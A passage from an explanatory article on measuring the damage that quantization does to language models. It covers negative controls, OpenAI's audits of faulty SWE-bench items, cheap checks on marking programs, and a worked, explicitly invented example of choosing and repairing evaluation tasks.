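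The data also include a comparison that is close to a negative control: going from 8 bits to 6 hardly changes perplexity, so it should hardly change accuracy. For four of the five models with a 6-bit version, scores on MMLU-Pro and CRUXEval moved by at most 1.3 points. But Llama 3 8B fell by about 6 points on MMLU-Pro and rose by about 6 on CRUXEval, although its perplexity was the same to two decimal places. If 20% of answers flipped, each change is around four standard errors or more, so chance is an unlikely explanation and a difference in set-up seems more probable.

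The choice of baseline affects the result. Compared with the 8-bit version, the 2-bit Llama 3 8B lost 20 points on MMLU-Pro and 6 on CRUXEval, which suggests that its knowledge suffered far more than its understanding of code. Compared with the 6-bit version, it lost 15 points on MMLU-Pro and 12 on CRUXEval, so the gap between the two losses was 3 points instead of 14.

### Auditing the items

Controls test a task as a whole, but individual items can also be broken. If a marking program rejects correct solutions, both the original and the modified model will fail the item, so it can't show that the modified model has lost an ability. A wrong answer key in a multiple-choice test is worse, because forgetting the answer raises a model's expected score on that item. A model that knows the answer gets no marks, while one that guesses among four options matches the key a quarter of the time.

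OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports how common such faults were in a benchmark that most developers used. Each problem describes a fault in a real program, and hidden tests decide whether the model has fixed it. OpenAI picked the 138 problems, out of 500, that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

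- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One would only accept a solution that contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
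- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

That makes 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. A modification that cut a model's success rate on the other 418 problems from 80% to 40% would then lower its overall score by 33 points instead of 40.

Some models solve problems of this kind for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it recalled a setting from the program's release notes. The tests required that setting, but the description didn't clearly ask for it. If fine-tuning made the model forget those notes, its score would fall even if its programming ability hadn't changed.

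OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, so the audit could reveal little about tests that are too lenient. OpenAI's later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* looked for both kinds of fault in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 tasks as broken, and a panel of five engineers per task classed 249 that way. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is unusable and has withdrawn its recommendation.

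The engineers judged that 9.4% of the tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, about twice as many as the agents found. Such tests are especially harmful when a developer wants to show that compression did no damage, because if the compressed model starts to leave fixes incomplete, the tests will still mark them as correct.

Most experimenters can't hire engineers, but some checks are cheap. One is to run the marking program on a known correct answer and a known wrong answer to each item. It should accept the first and reject the second. The research group Epoch AI uses only the 484 problems that it could validate on its own computers, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Open Evals recommends reading 50 random items by hand. If 16% of the items are faulty, about eight of the 50 should be, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1 in 5,000. If all 50 are sound, the true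 share of faulty items is probably below 6%.

The items that flip in the negative and positive controls are also worth reading, because the result of a paired comparison depends on them. The reader should not know which model gave which answer, or they may be tempted to look harder for faults in the items that count against the expected result.

There is little evidence on how often published studies skip these checks. Open Evals believe that most people never look at the items, but they give no figures. Davidsson and Nugues report margins of error for perplexity but not for accuracy. They also don't mention running an unchanged model a second time, which might have explained the odd results for Llama 3 8B. Even the most widely used benchmarks can go a long time without a thorough audit. OpenAI, for example, published its audit of SWE-bench Verified a year and a half after releasing the benchmark.

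### Choosing among five candidate tasks

Suppose a developer plans to quantize a model to 4 bits and wants to detect a loss of one tenth of the ability behind each score. The developer has five candidate tasks, all invented for this example. The flip rates come from a pilot with a different 4-bit method. The developer counts the flips without looking at their direction, to avoid favouring tasks that make compression look harmless. The shortcut rate is the share of questions that a model can answer from cues alone, estimated by tests such as hiding the question.

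| Task | Baseline | Chance | Items | Flip rate | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **School science, four options** | 74% | 25% | 3,000 | 8% | 4% |
| **Graduate science, four options** | 31% | 25% | 200 | 15% | 2% |
| **Maths, written answers** | 62% | 0% | 250 | 20% | 0% |
| **Reading, two options** | 85% | 50% | 1,500 | 7% | 40% |
| **Finding facts in long texts, written answers** | 96% | 0% | 400 | 5% | 0% |

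A model without the ability would still answer the shortcut questions and guess the rest. With a shortcut rate *c* and *k* options, its score would be

floor = *c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*

For written answers, the floor is simply *c*. The score can fall from the baseline to this floor, and a tenth of that distance has to be at least as large as the minimum detectable effect, 2.8 × √(*f*/*N*). In percentage points:

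| Task | Floor | Room to fall | A tenth of the room | Minimum detectable effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **School science** | 28.0 | 46.0 | 4.6 | 1.4 | Accept |
| **Graduate science** | 26.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 7.7 | Reject |
| **Maths** | 0 | 62.0 | 6.2 | 7.9 | Repair |
| **Reading** | 70.0 | 15.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | Repair |
| **Long texts** | 0 | 96.0 | 9.6 | 3.1 | Accept for now |

The developer rejects the graduate science test because the score could fall by only 4.5 points even if quantization destroyed all the knowledge behind it. The developer can keep the maths test by using 500 problems instead of 250, which lowers the minimum detectable effect to 5.6 points, below the required 6.2.

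The model scores 85% on the reading test's 1,500 questions, but shortcuts leave that score little room to fall. Deleting the 600 shortcut questions wouldn't be enough. The baseline on the other 900 would be 75%, which would raise a tenth of the room to 2.5 points, but if all 105 flips were among those questions, the minimum detectable effect would rise to 3.2 points. The developer instead rewords the questions so that the model has to write its own answers. In a new pilot, the model scores 58% with a flip rate of 14% and no sign of shortcuts. The repaired test is good enough because the minimum detectable effect is now 2.7 points, which is less than a tenth of the room, 5.8 points.

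The four remaining tasks then go through the controls:

| Task | Unmodified | Second run | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **School science** | 74% | 74% | 68% | 41% |
| **Maths (500 problems)** | 62% | 61% | 45% | 12% |
| **Reading (written answers)** | 58% | 58% | 52% | 30% |
| **Long texts** | 96% | 96% | 96% | 95% |

The first three tasks behave as they should. The score on the long-text task hardly changes, even at 2 bits, when the model can barely do maths. To find out why, the developer reads 50 of the items and sees that each has a code number hidden in a novel, where it stands out from the surrounding text. The 2-bit model may still be able to spot such a number. But the product's users will search contracts for one clause among many similar ones, which this task doesn't test.

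The developer rejects the task and writes 400 questions about real contracts, in which the wrong clauses resemble the right one. The developer can't test the 4-bit model until the new task passes the same checks, because without that task the set would contain no long inputs.
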